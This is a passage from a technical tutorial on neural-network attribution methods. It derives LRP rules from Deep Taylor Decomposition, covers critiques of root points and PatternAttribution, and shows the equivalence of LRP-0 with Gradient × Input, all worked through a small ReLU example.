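In LRP-αβ, the weights for positive and negative contributions satisfy α − β = 1, so that the total is conserved:

R_j = Σ_k (α·(a_j·w_jk)⁺ / Σ_i (a_i·w_ik)⁺ − β·(a_j·w_jk)⁻ / Σ_i (a_i·w_ik)⁻)·R_k

Each of the first two corresponds to a choice of expansion point. For LRP-ε the point is δ·a, the activations scaled down by

δ = ε / (a_k + ε)

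As ε goes to zero, the point moves to the origin and the rule becomes LRP-0. For positive ε, the point is not a root, because the neuron still has a fraction δ of its activation there. That fraction of the relevance is the constant term of the expansion, which is why LRP-ε loses relevance. With ε = 1, the expansion point for h1 is (1, 0.5), where h1 has half its value.

LRP-γ uses a true root. Its search direction is v_j = a_j·(1 + γ) for inputs with a positive weight and v_j = a_j for the rest, so the search lowers the positively weighted inputs faster than the others. For h1 with γ = 1, the direction is (4, 1) and the root is (2/3, 2/3). With γ = 0, the root is the origin. As γ grows, the root approaches (1, 1), the root of the z⁺-rule.

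For h1, LRP-γ divides the relevance of 2 into 8/3 for x1 and −2/3 for x2. The contributions to h2 are 4 from x1, 4 from x2 and −1 from the bias, which sum to 7, so h2's relevance of 3 splits into 12/7, 12/7 and −3/7. The totals are 4.38 for x1, 1.05 for x2 and −0.43 for the bias. With γ = 9, x1 receives 3.64 and x2 receives 1.43, already close to the 3.5 and 1.5 given by the z⁺-rule.

These derivations let the search scale down the bias like any other input, but in the network the bias is fixed. If the search for h2 can change only x1 and x2, the root is (0.5, 0.25), the bias receives no relevance, and LRP-γ gives 4.17 and 0.83. The usual formula therefore follows from DTD only if one accepts root points with a bias value that never occurs in the network.

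Samek, Arras and colleagues use the position of the root to explain how the rules behave. LRP-0 expands at the origin, far from the data, and they suggest that this brings irrelevant factors into the explanation and makes it noisy. The points for LRP-ε and LRP-γ are closer to the data. For h1, (2, 1) is 2.24 from the origin, 1.12 from the LRP-ε point and 1.37 from the LRP-γ root. Their account of the noise is plausible, but they do not test whether distance from the data causes it.

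### Which rules can be derived

Samek, Arras and colleagues also list which rules DTD can justify. The results below for the running example network apply each rule only in the lower layer, with relevances of 2 and 3 on the hidden units.

| Rule | Derivable from DTD | x1 | x2 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | yes | 6 | 0 | −1 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | yes | 3.5 | 0.5 | −0.75 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | yes | 4.38 | 1.05 | −0.43 |
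| LRP-αβ, α = 1, β = 0 | yes | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | no | 7 | 1 | −3 |
| flat | no | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| w² | yes, first layer | 1.6 | 3.4 | 0 |
| z^B, inputs from 0 to 3 | yes, first layer | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

The flat rule gives every input of a neuron the same share, and people use it to produce a coarser heatmap. In general, it cannot be a Taylor expansion. Each first-order term of a Taylor expansion is a weight times a change in an input, so an input with zero weight must receive nothing, but the flat rule still gives it an equal share. The flat rule can agree with the z^B-rule in the running network because that network has no zero weights.

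DTD can derive LRP-αβ only for α = 1 and β = 0, so it does not justify α = 2 and β = 1, the best-known LRP setting for image classifiers. The list does not include a reason, but the general rule for one layer suggests one. A search direction that reproduces α = 2 and β = 1 exists, but for h2 it leads to x1 = −1 and x2 = −0.5, which is outside the domain of ReLU activations. The same happens whenever a neuron's activation is more than half the sum of its positive contributions.

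Knowing which rules can be derived also isn't enough to choose one. The derivable rules assign x2 between 0 and 3.4 out of 5, and people often use different rules for different layers.

### The two-layer MNIST experiment

Montavon and colleagues tested both relevance models on the two-digit MNIST task, this time with two layers of nonlinearity. The first layer had 400 detection units, summed in groups of four into 100 pooled units, and the second layer had another 400, summed into the output. They trained the min-max model for the first layer to match the relevances that the z⁺-rule produced in the second, and used the z^B-rule to propagate relevance to the pixels.

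Conservation and positivity were measured as for the one-layer network. Taylor decomposition of the whole function gave positive scores but lost relevance. The min-max model nearly conserved relevance, the training-free model conserved it fully, and neither produced negative scores.

They judged the heatmaps by eye. Sensitivity analysis and whole-function Taylor decomposition gave noisy and incomplete heatmaps, and the added depth seemed to make these heatmaps worse. The two relevance models gave complete heatmaps of similar quality, much like those for the one-layer network. This similarity is some evidence that the min-max model is not worth the extra training.

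The conservation plot does not test the assumption that c_k is constant. The training-free model's shares add up to 1 whether or not c_k is constant, because c_k no longer appears in the formula. The plot tests more for the min-max model, where any deviation from the diagonal shows how far the trained model's prediction was from the true relevance.

The tutorial adds two tests on a convolutional MNIST network. In one, Montavon and colleagues moved a handwritten "2" from left to right and added up the relevance in each quarter of the image. The output changed slowly, and only the DTD scores changed reasonably smoothly with it. The scores from sensitivity analysis and simple Taylor decomposition varied strongly. In the other test, they blacked out patches of 4 by 4 pixels, starting with the most relevant, and recorded how quickly the output fell. It fell faster when DTD selected the patches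 than when either of the other two methods did. This second test can provide evidence against a heatmap, but they present it as an illustration and caution that the result depends partly on how one removes the pixels.

### Demonstrations on ImageNet

For large networks, Montavon and colleagues used only the training-free model. They applied it to CaffeNet and GoogleNet, two existing classifiers trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. They used the z^B-rule in the first layer and the z⁺-rule in the layers above it. Searching for a root of the whole function would have required too much computation.

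Neither network was built to meet DTD's conditions. Some biases were positive, so Montavon and colleagues treated these as additional neurons that could receive relevance. For example, a neuron max(0, x1 + 2·x2 + 1) has a value of 5 at (2, 1), and its bias receives a fifth of the relevance. The pixel scores therefore may not add up to the full output. The backward pass also skipped the normalization layers. For networks trained with explanation in mind, the tutorial recommends forcing biases to be zero or negative and preferring sum-pooling to max-pooling.

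The evidence here is entirely visual. Heatmaps for eight photographs show relevance on, among other things, the dorsal fin of a shark, the head of a cat, the wheels of a motorcycle and both frogs in a photograph of two. Sensitivity analysis put most of its relevance on a few pixels. DTD did less well on overlapping sheep against a background of the same colour and on a scooter in a busy street, where it assigned much of the relevance to the background. For a ninth photograph, of a volcano, it put relevance on both sides of the mountain's outline. Up close, the volcano heatmaps also show that the two networks' first-layer filters move across the image in different steps, four pixels in CaffeNet and two in GoogleNet.

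Montavon and colleagues consider the GoogleNet heatmaps better because these put more relevance on the object, and they attribute this to the network's higher accuracy. The photographs cannot establish that, because a heatmap that covers the object looks right to a person whether or not the network used those pixels. Montavon and colleagues made no measurements to determine whether it did.

In their 2016 paper, Samek, Montavon and colleagues altered the highest-scoring regions of ImageNet images first and found that the classification score fell faster with LRP than with sensitivity analysis. But the LRP heatmaps they show use α = 2 and β = 1, so the result is little evidence for or against the rules that DTD supports.

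### Learning the root from data

Every rule so far sets the search direction from the weights, the activations or the limits of the input domain. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) argue in *Learning how to explain neural networks* that this cannot work in general, because the right direction depends on the data. Their method, PatternAttribution, learns a direction for each neuron from training examples.

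They divide a neuron's input into a signal, which carries information about the output, and a distractor, which does not. In their example, the signal is y·(1, 0), where y is the quantity to be predicted, and the distractor is a random multiple of (1, 1). A linear model needs the weights (1, −1) to recover y. The second input contains no information about y and has a nonzero weight only because subtracting it removes the distractor from the first input.

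Unit h1 in the running network has these same weights. If its inputs came from such data, the point (2, 1) would be the sum of the signal (1, 0) and the distractor (1, 1). The distractor is a root of h1, and using it as the root point assigns all of h1's relevance of 2 to x1, as the z⁺-rule does.

But other data would lead to the same weights. If the signal were y·(0.5, −0.5), the root would be (1.5, 1.5) and each input would receive 1, as under the w²-rule. If it were y·(2, 1), the root would be the origin and the scores would be 4 and −2, as under LRP-0. The weights and the input are the same in all three cases, so no rule that uses only these can be right for all of them.

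To find the direction, which they call the pattern p, Kindermans and colleagues require that what remains after removing the signal should have no covariance with the neuron's output y. For a linear neuron with input vector x this gives

p = cov(x, y) / var(y)

A ReLU neuron only has to cancel the distractor when it is active, so its pattern uses averages E₊ over the examples that activate it:

p₊ = (E₊[x·y] − E₊[x]·E[y]) / (wᵀE₊[x·y] − wᵀE₊[x]·E[y])

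where y is the output before the ReLU. The denominator scales the pattern so that Σ_j w_jk·p_jk = 1, which makes the resulting rule conservative:

R_j = Σ_k w_jk·p_jk·R_k

In code, this is an ordinary gradient computation with w_jk·p_jk in place of each weight. *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019) implements it by changing a few parameters of PatternNet, a companion method that reconstructs the signal. The rule can produce negative scores because a pattern and a weight can have opposite signs. Once training has fixed the patterns, an active neuron always divides its relevance in the same proportions, a limitation the rule shares with the w²-rule.

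Kindermans and colleagues tested the patterns on VGG-16 with the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. For each neuron, they measured how well a linear function could predict the output from the supposed distractor. A good signal estimate should leave little to predict. Using the weights as the direction, as the w²-rule does, removed some of the information in the first layer but was hardly better than a random direction in higher layers. The learned patterns removed much more throughout. This measure can't assess LRP-0, which treats the whole input as signal and so leaves no distractor.

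They also replaced patches of 9 by 9 pixels with their average colour, in order of relevance. The network's confidence fell fastest, by a large margin, when the ReLU version of the patterns determined the order. The linear version did worse than both the w²-rule and LRP-0, even though it had done about as well as the ReLU version for individual neurons in most convolutional layers. So a better root for each neuron does not guarantee a better explanation of the network. The comparison left out the z⁺-rule, so it does not show whether learned roots improve on the rule that DTD recommends for hidden layers.

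## Whether the Taylor argument justifies the rules

People have cited the Taylor derivation of LRP's rules as a reason to trust the heatmaps. Sixt and Landgraf quote a 2022 overview, co-written by one of LRP's inventors, which says LRP's theory makes it "a trustworthy and robust explanation method". Sixt and Landgraf examine the theory and conclude that it could justify virtually any heatmap.

In a short workshop paper, *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks*, the inventors of LRP explain that they developed the theory by starting from the Taylor decomposition of a single neuron, which they regarded as correct. They then added input constraints and further layers, trying to deviate from it as little as possible. The dispute is about how much of the single-neuron argument still holds with the added layers.

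### The linear-region condition

If the root x̃ lies outside the linear region of the input x, the slope at x̃ can be very different from the slope at x. Sixt and Landgraf point out that the error of a first-order expansion then has no bound.

They accept DTD's roots for a single neuron, because these lie on the edge of the region where it is active.

They do object to using the origin as an expansion point. In their reading, Montavon and colleagues required biases of at most zero so that the origin would be a root. The running network's output is zero at the origin, but h2 has a pre-activation of −1 there, so the unit is off and its gradient is (0, 0). Expanding h2 from the origin gives 0 + 0·2 + 0·1 = 0 at (2, 1), where its actual value is 3, so the origin is not a valid expansion point for h2.

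This counterexample is a weaker objection to the z⁺-rule than to LRP-0. The z⁺-rule expands h2 at (0.5, 0.25), where the slope on the active side is still (1, 2). LRP-0 expands at the origin, which works only if the bias shrinks to zero along with the inputs.

### Why recursion does not help

Sixt and Landgraf prove that, in a deep network, the valid region for a root in any layer is no larger than the region where the network is linear from that layer upwards.

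The proof starts at the output and works down. The relevance there is the output itself, so the two regions are the same. One layer down, a root must map to a point that is valid for the layer above and must also avoid the kinks of its own layer. Each further layer can therefore only shrink the valid region or leave it unchanged. This undercuts a main reason for expanding one neuron at a time, which was to escape the tiny linear regions of the whole network.

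We can see the problem by adding a threshold to the running network, so that the output becomes

y = max(0, 2·h1 + h2 − 4)

At (2, 1) the output is 1 and the gradient is still (3, 0). The z⁺-rule gives h1 a relevance of 0.4 and h2 a relevance of 0.6. The root for h1 is still (1, 1), but 2·h1 + h2 is only 2 there, so the output unit is off and the network's gradient is zero. All the roots in the earlier table for the w²-, z⁺- and z^B-rules fail the same way, because 2·h1 + h2 is at most 3.5 at each.

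The z⁺-rule still conserves relevance, assigning 0.7 to x1 and 0.3 to x2, but these scores are not the terms of a valid Taylor expansion of the network.

### Roots that stay fixed

Suppose that all roots do lie in the right region, and that they stay where they are when the input changes slightly. Sixt and Landgraf prove that DTD then reduces to

R(x) = R(x̃) + ∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x̃)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. With the root at the origin and no relevance there, this is the gradient times the input. That was already known for LRP-0, and the proof extends it to other fixed roots.

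The proof applies the product rule to DTD's relevance formula, in which a neuron's relevance is a slope times the difference between its activation and the root. Inside a linear region the slope is constant, so its derivative is zero. The root is fixed, so the derivative of the difference is 1. The derivative of the relevance is therefore the slope, and by the chain rule the slopes of successive layers multiply to give the network's ordinary gradient.

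Sixt and Landgraf consider it sensible to use a fixed root for each linear region, because one would have to search for each root only once. But the explanation could then jump when the input crosses into another region, and DTD was supposed to be more stable than the gradient.

Their formula has one root x̃ for the whole input layer, whereas DTD can use a different root for each hidden unit. In the original running network, the gradient for x2 is zero because it is the sum of −2 through h1 and +2 through h2. With a shared root, both parts are multiplied by the same difference, x2 − x̃2, so x2 always receives 0. The z⁺-rule uses separate roots, which give a difference of 0 for h1 and 0.75 for h2, so x2 receives −2·0 + 2·0.75 = 1.5. Freezing these two roots would not change that score, so even fixed roots can give a result that no single root could if they differ between hidden units.

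### Roots that move with the input

The roots in DTD's actual rules change with the input. Under the z⁺-rule, for example, the root for h1 is (x2, x2). The derivative of the difference between activation and root is then 1 minus the derivative of the root, instead of 1, and this factor changes the slope that reaches the next layer down.

A root's Jacobian matrix contains its derivatives with respect to the layer's inputs. DTD does not constrain this matrix, so different choices of it can produce different scores for the same network and input. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that DTD can justify any explanation and is therefore insufficient as a theory.

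Here is how that could happen in the running network, again without the threshold. When expanding the output, let the root for h1 be s1·(h1 − 1) and the root for h2 be s2·(h2 − 3), where s1 and s2 are numbers of our choice. Both roots are zero at (2, 1), so the hidden units keep their relevances of 2 and 3. But the slopes of these relevances are now 2·(1 − s1) and 1 − s2. If we keep (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.25) as expansion points for the inputs, the scores are

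x1: 2·(1 − s1) + 1.5·(1 − s2)

x2: 1.5·(1 − s2)

With s1 = s2 = 0, x1 receives the usual 3.5 and x2 the usual 1.5. With s1 = −1.5 and s2 = 1, x1 receives 5 and x2 receives 0. With s1 = 3.5 and s2 = −7/3, x1 receives 0 and x2 receives 5. Any other pair of scores is possible too.

DTD requires every expansion to start from a true root, which rules out this construction. With s1 = 3.5, the relevance of h1 at (1, 1) is 7, so (1, 1) is no longer a root. Under this requirement, h1 must pass on exactly 2 and h2 exactly 3. Sixt and Landgraf treat the requirement as a recommendation, since Taylor's theorem does not need it. The claim that DTD can produce "any explanation" is therefore too strong for the method as Montavon and colleagues use it. The weaker claim, that DTD does not determine the explanation, holds even if we enforce all of their conditions, because x1 can still receive anything from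 1 to 4.

Sixt and Landgraf contrast DTD with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Four axioms determine Shapley values uniquely, but DTD has no comparable result. They also quote advice from LRP's developers that users should inspect the layers of their network and ask "what kind of explanation is most understandable".

### Smooth activations

Replacing the ReLU with a smooth approximation such as softplus, ln(1 + e^z), would remove the kinks. The function could then be expanded around any point, but a first-order expansion would no longer be exact. In the running network, h2 has a pre-activation of −1 at the origin and 3 at (2, 1). With softplus, the first-order expansion from the origin gives 1.39 at (2, 1), where the true value is 3.05. A softplus unit also has no exact root, because its output is always above zero.

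Additional layers make this harder. The proof for ReLU networks relied on the derivative of the slope being zero, which is not the case for a smooth activation. Sixt and Landgraf show that each layer then requires differentiating the relevance of the layer above again, so a network with n layers involves derivatives of order n. They consider it unclear how such chains of derivatives behave. The same extra terms appear in transformers and in LSTMs, a type of recurrent network.

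### The root-point experiment

Sixt and Landgraf also tested whether the roots of the training-free model lie in the right region. Their network had ten inputs, three ReLU layers of ten units each, random weights, and biases of at most zero. For 1,000 random inputs with an output above 0.1, they calculated the roots for LRP-0, LRP-γ with γ = 1, the w²-rule and the z⁺-rule, and compared the gradient at each root with the gradient at the input. If all the roots were valid, the gradients would always match.

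None of the four rules gave matching gradients in every case. For LRP-γ, the gradients matched in 38.70 percent of cases. The share of valid roots could be even lower, because two separate regions can have the same gradient.

Sixt and Landgraf also checked whether moving to the root changed the network's output. For LRP-γ, the output stayed exactly the same in 13.85 percent of cases, and they argue that such roots cannot explain the output. Some of these cases may be harmless, though, because the root of an inactive neuron is the input itself.

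Sixt and Landgraf did not train the network, because one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They expect deeper networks, which can have many more linear regions, to do worse. But an untrained network with ten inputs is weak evidence about how often roots fail in a trained image classifier.

Their formula for the roots in the main text also bases the step length on the neuron's activation, while the pseudocode in their appendix bases it on relevance. The two agree only if the factor c_k between activation and relevance is 1. In the running network, h1 has an activation of 1 and a relevance of 2, so the pseudocode steps twice as far and ends at (0, 1) instead of (1, 1). Their comparison with an existing implementation of DTD would not have revealed this, because the resulting scores are the same.

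If the experiment used the longer or shorter steps, some of the points it tested were not DTD's roots, so its percentages are unreliable. The conclusion that roots can leave the region would still be correct, because in the network with the threshold, the proper root for h1 is (1, 1), which lies outside the region.

### Whether the factor is constant

The rules for deep networks also depend on the assumption that c_k is constant. Montavon and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that two nested sums dilute the influence of each activation. Sixt and Landgraf reply that no factor can be constant for all inputs, since another input can lead to a completely different output and hence a different amount of relevance. They accept that c_k could be approximately constant near the input, but only if the root stays in the same linear region.

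In the network with the threshold, the relevance model can be wrong outside that region. If we keep x2 at 1 and lower x1 from 2, the factor for h1 falls from 0.4 to zero at x1 = 5/3, where the output unit switches off. At that point h1 is still 2/3, so the relevance model predicts a relevance of 0.27, but the true relevance is zero.

Even inside the region, the relevance is not a linear function of the input, because the z⁺-rule divides by a sum of activations. Expanding the true relevance of h1 from its actual root at (5/3, 1) gives 0.33 instead of 0.4. The argument from nested sums suggests that this error is smaller in a wide network than in one with two hidden units. That argument does not help with the threshold, because a single unit in an upper layer can switch off regardless of how many inputs it has.

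The assumption holds exactly when a network has no biases and the search shrinks all activations by the same factor, because the numerator and denominator of c_k then shrink by the same factor too. Without its bias, the original running network has factors of 2 for both inputs under the z⁺-rule, at both (2, 1) and (1, 0.5). With the bias, the factors fall from 1.75 and 1.5 at (2, 1) to 1.5 and 1 at (1, 0.5). But such a search leads to LRP-0, not to the z⁺-rule.

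### A proof or a design method

DTD does not prove that the rules give the Taylor terms of a deep network. Such a proof would need every root to lie in the right linear region, and the rules do not ensure that. DTD also does not prove that any particular rule is correct, because its conditions allow many roots. The propositions about fixed roots and smooth activations concern two ways of repairing the theory and do not in themselves refute it. They show that fixing the roots leads back towards the gradient, while using smooth activations requires higher-order derivatives.

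DTD establishes a result about the relevance model. A relevance neuron is a single ReLU unit, so its Taylor expansion is exact, and the z⁺-rule scores are the first-order terms of that expansion. These scores describe the real network only as well as the relevance model fits it. Montavon and colleagues claim only that LRP corresponds "in some cases" to a deep Taylor decomposition.

The Taylor argument is enough for a method of designing rules. A designer chooses a root, derives a formula, and can tell from the formula whether the scores will be conservative and positive. Other roots give other rules, but this is not a problem for a designer, who expects to make choices. The linear-region objection still matters to a designer as a warning that the approximation may be inaccurate.

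A rule can meet both of these conditions and still give poor scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, notes that some LRP rules give relevance to a dummy feature, which is one that has no effect on the output. Consider

f(x1, x2) = max(0, x1 + x2) − max(0, x2)

For non-negative inputs, this network computes x1. At (2, 1) the output is 2, and the z⁺-rule assigns all of it to the first unit because the second has a negative output weight. The first unit then passes 4/3 to x1 and 2/3 to x2, so a third of the relevance goes to an input that does not affect the output. If we build the same function from the single unit max(0, x1), the z⁺-rule gives x2 no relevance. LRP-0 gives x2 a score of 0 in both networks.

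DTD does not reveal such problems, or show that the z⁺-rule's explanations can be unaffected by the later layers. *When Explanations Lie* attributes this second problem to the rule's non-negative matrices, whose product converges to rank one. Sixt and Landgraf therefore recommend using several explanation methods, along with a range of metrics and user tests.

Much recent work on LRP does not depend on the Taylor argument. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* studies how large LRP scores can become and how their averages converge, which requires no root points. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) treats α, β, γ and ε as free "interpretability-hyperparameters" to set or optimize. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that using different rules in different layers produces heatmaps empirically more faithful to the model than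 any single rule does.

LRP rules are easiest to judge when researchers know in advance which inputs matter. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) compares the rules on artificial graphs with known signal nodes. When these nodes formed a hub, a pathway or a cascade, the model's test accuracy was perfect, so errors in the explanations probably did not come from the model missing the signal. LRP-ε and LRP-γ ranked a signal node first every time and placed about 93 to 98 percent of the relevance on signal nodes. LRP-αβ and the z⁺-rule ranked a signal node first about 60 to 64 percent of the time and placed about 55 to 67 percent of the relevance on signal nodes. All the rules had difficulty with a sparser signal, on which the model was only about 80 percent accurate.

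These results are for one type of network and artificial data, so they may not carry over to image classifiers. But LRP-γ and the z⁺-rule can both be derived from DTD, and the z⁺-rule, the original DTD recommendation for hidden layers, did much worse than LRP-γ.

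## Gradient × Input

The dispute over root points matters least for LRP-0, because in a ReLU network this rule gives the same scores as Gradient × Input, which multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to it:

R_i = x_i·∂f/∂x_i

At (2, 1) the running network's gradient of (3, 0) gives the familiar scores of 6 and 0.

In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) use an example to explain why one would multiply the gradient by the input. A model predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments, as 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. The gradient (1.05, 10) shows that the next dollar should go into x2. But if the person has put $100,000 into x1 and $1,000 into x2, then x1 accounts for $105,000 of the predicted $115,000, and only the product of gradient and input reflects this.

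For a nonlinear model, the score estimates how far the output would fall if we set the input to zero, but it can be wrong. In the running example, x1 has a score of 6, but setting it to zero lowers the output by only 4, from 5 to 1, because h1 switches off as x1 decreases and the slope falls from 3 to 1.

The scores also depend on what counts as zero. Suppose we record the first input as u1 = x1 − 2 and adjust the biases so that the network's outputs stay the same. At our input u1 is 0, so both scores are now 0 and the biases account for the whole output. Similarly, the heatmap for an image can change when black pixels have the value −0.5 instead of 0.

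### Why LRP-0 gives the same scores

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) proved the equivalence in *Not Just A Black Box*, which introduced an early version of DeepLIFT. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) also proved it in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*.

The proof works backwards from the output. Write g_k for the derivative of the output with respect to the activation a_k, and suppose that neuron k has the relevance R_k = a_k·g_k. This is true of the output neuron, whose relevance is y and whose derivative with respect to itself is 1. LRP-0 divides by the neuron's total input, which for an active ReLU neuron is the same number as its activation a_k. So

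R_j = Σ_k (a_j·w_jk / a_k)·a_k·g_k = a_j·Σ_k w_jk·g_k

The activation a_k cancels. By the chain rule, the remaining sum over active neurons is the derivative of the output with respect to a_j, which gives R_j = a_j·g_j. The same step applies at each lower layer down to the input. Inactive neurons make no difference because their relevance and derivative are both zero.

In the example network, h2 has an activation of 3 and passes (2/3)·3·1 = 2 to x1. The two 3s cancel, leaving x1's value, 2, multiplied by the two weights along the path, which are both 1.

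The activation cancels only if the denominator includes the bias. Without the bias, LRP-0 would divide by 4 at h2, which would not cancel the activation of 3, and the result would be the same 5.5 and −0.5 as before.

The equivalence between Gradient × Input and LRP-0 also requires each linear piece of the activation function to lie on a line through the origin, as both pieces of the ReLU do. Shrikumar and colleagues require only piecewise linearity, which is too loose. A unit that clips its input to the range from −1 to 1 is piecewise linear, but at an input of 2 its output is 1 and its slope is 0. Gradient × Input then assigns zero to the unit's inputs, while LRP-0 still distributes the full 1 among them.

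The proof covers LRP-0, and LRP-ε in the limit where ε goes to zero. It does not cover the rest of the LRP family. The z⁺-rule's scores of 3.5 and 1.5 are not the gradient times the input, and neither are LRP-γ's. (Sixt and Landgraf's result on fixed roots extends the identity in another direction, to expansion points other than the origin.)

### When the scores add up to the output

Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions explains when Gradient × Input conserves relevance. A function is homogeneous of degree d if scaling all its inputs by a positive factor t scales its output by t to the power d:

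f(t·x) = t^d·f(x)

Differentiating both sides with respect to t and then setting t = 1 gives the theorem:

Σ_i x_i·∂f/∂x_i = d·f(x)

The left side is the sum of the Gradient × Input scores. A ReLU network without biases has degree one, so its scores add up to the output. For a function of degree d, the sum is d times the output.

Without its bias, the running network has h1 = 1 and h2 = 4 at (2, 1), and its output is 6. The gradient is still (3, 0) and the scores are still 6 and 0, but now they conserve relevance.

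The theorem also accounts for the missing amount when there are biases. If we scale the biases along with the inputs, the network again has degree one, so

Σ_i x_i·∂f/∂x_i + Σ_k b_k·∂f/∂b_k = f(x)

The running example's network has one bias, −1, and the derivative of the output with respect to it is 1, so the equation becomes 6 − 1 = 5. LRP-0 also assigned −1 to the bias. The gap between the sum of the scores and the output depends on the input, because only the biases of active neurons contribute to it. At (0.5, 0.1), h2 is off and the bias contributes nothing, so the scores of 1 and −0.2 add up to exactly the output, 0.8.

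Removing the biases from a network's definition may not close the gap, because batch normalization, which rescales and shifts activations, usually adds a constant shift after training.

### LRP as a modified gradient

The two methods differ outside ReLU networks, and Ancona and colleagues give a formula that shows how. By the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to an input is a sum over all paths between them. Each path contributes the product of its weights and the slopes f′(z) of its activation functions, where z is a neuron's total input. In the running example, the path from x1 through h1 contributes 1·1·2 = 2 and the path through h2 contributes 1·1·1 = 1, so the gradient is 3.

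A modified gradient keeps the paths and the weights but replaces each slope f′(z) with some other factor g(z). Ancona and colleagues prove that LRP-ε is the input times a modified gradient with

g(z) = f(z)/z

The proof uses the same cancellation argument, except that a neuron's activation f(z) no longer equals the z in the denominator, so a factor of f(z)/z remains at every neuron. The proof relies on ε being small enough to neglect. For a ReLU, the factor is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative, the same as the slope, so Gradient × Input is a special case. The formula also makes the method easy to program, since an ordinary gradient routine can compute it with f(z)/z in place of the slope.

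For tanh, which passes through the origin, f(z)/z is the average slope between 0 and z. A single neuron tanh(x1 + x2) outputs 0.96 at (1, 1). The slope at z = 2 is only 0.07, so Gradient × Input gives each input 0.07 and leaves most of the output unassigned. The average slope is 0.48, so LRP-0 gives each input 0.48. LRP-0 is arguably better here because it conserves the total and its scores stay moderate near z = 0, where the average slope approaches the slope at zero, which is 1.

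The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is also S-shaped, but its value at zero is 0.5, so the ratio f(z)/z has no limit as z approaches zero. Suppose a sigmoid neuron receives 1 from one input and −0.99 from another. Its total input is 0.01, its output is 0.5025, and the ratio is about 50, so LRP-0 assigns 50.25 to the first input and −49.75 to the second. If the negative contribution changes to −1.01, the output barely changes, but the scores become −49.75 and 50.25. Both pairs of scores add up to the output, so a method can satisfy conservation and still have this instability.

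The problem arises because the neuron outputs 0.5 even when its input is zero. We can write the sigmoid as 0.5 + 0.5·tanh(z/2) and move the constant into the bias of the next layer. The network still computes the same function, but LRP-0 now assigns about 0.25 and −0.25 to the two inputs and 0.5 to the bias.

Ancona and colleagues trained convolutional networks on MNIST with four activation functions and observed this failure with two of them, sigmoid and softplus (which equals 0.69 at zero). For these two, the LRP-ε scores concentrated on a few pixels. When they removed random sets of pixels, the sum of the removed scores also predicted the change in the output poorly. They suggest the unbounded ratio as a likely cause but do not test it separately, though the arithmetic above strongly supports this explanation.

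GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that is common in transformers, avoids the problem. It multiplies z by a probability that rises from 0 to 1 as z increases, so f(z)/z equals that probability. This is consistent with a remark in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* that passing relevance unchanged through the activation function works for GELU units in practice.

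### What ε changes

In a ReLU network, LRP-ε replaces the slope of 1 at each active neuron with

a_k/(a_k + ε)

With ε = 1 in the lower layer, h1 gets a factor of 1/2 and h2 gets a factor of 3/4. The modified gradient is (1.75, 0.5) instead of (3, 0), which gives the scores of 3.5 and 0.5 in the earlier table. With ε = 0.01, the scores are 5.95 and 0.01, which are close to those of LRP-0.

A ReLU network does not need ε to guard against small denominators, because the small activation in the denominator cancels. As Shrikumar and colleagues point out, one can compute Gradient × Input directly, without the division. In such a network, ε weakens the paths through neurons that are only slightly active. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) write in *Robust Explainability* that a large ε reduces noise and makes the heatmap sparser, since only the strongest contributions remain.

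A further benefit appears where a neuron switches on or off. In the running network, unit h1 is slightly active at (2, 1.99) and off at (2, 2.01), but the output barely changes, from 5.00 to 5.02.

| Rule in the lower layer | x1, x2 at (2, 1.99) | x1, x2 at (2, 2.01) |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0, or Gradient × Input | 6, 0 | 2, 4.02 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | 1.71, 3.28 | 1.67, 3.35 |
| z⁺ | 1.69, 3.31 | 1.67, 3.35 |

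The LRP-0 scores jump because h1 contributes its full slope until it switches off. Under LRP-ε, its factor is already close to zero by then, so the scores don't jump. (The bottom two rows agree so closely only because ε happens to equal the size of h2's bias.) A very small ε would still remove the jump in principle, but the scores would change from one pair to the other over such a tiny distance that a user would see no practical difference. So ε matters in practice when it is comparable to the activations, and at that size LRP-ε also loses a noticeable part of the relevance.

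The ε term does not really fix the problem for the sigmoid neuron above. Setting ε = 1 shrinks the scores from about ±50 to about ±0.5, but it also reduces their sum from 0.5025 to 0.005, so the rule discards 99 percent of the relevance.

### The noise that LRP-0 inherits

LRP-0 is the gradient times the input, so it has the gradient's noise. LRP's developers give this as their main reason for using other rules in most layers.

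Ancona and colleagues found that the gradient-based methods they tested, including LRP-ε, produced noisy heatmaps for Inception V3, a large image classifier. The methods were poor at predicting even whether a pixel raised or lowered the output. Woerl (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, traces part of the noise to the random weights at the start of training, and reduces it to an acceptable level by averaging over tens of separately trained networks.

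Multiplying by the input can add a different kind of noise. Kindermans and colleagues (2016) trained a small ReLU network with 200 hidden units on MNIST digits and added increasing amounts of random noise to the pixels. The gradient heatmap had some background noise, which stayed fairly stable. The LRP-0 heatmap was very crisp on clean digits but got steadily worse as the pixel noise increased. Part of the crispness was an artefact, because the background pixels of a clean digit are zero and therefore score zero whatever the gradient is. They judged the heatmaps by eye on a handful of digits, but the mechanism follows from the formula.

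LRP-0 correctly decomposes the linear function that the network computes for a given input, so they do not conclude that it is wrong about the network. They object that it treats the whole input as signal, which is also the objection behind PatternAttribution. Their complaint is that the scores are a poor guide to what matters in the image. The identity rules out, locally, the separate complaint that the scores misdescribe the network.

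### Bounds on the scores

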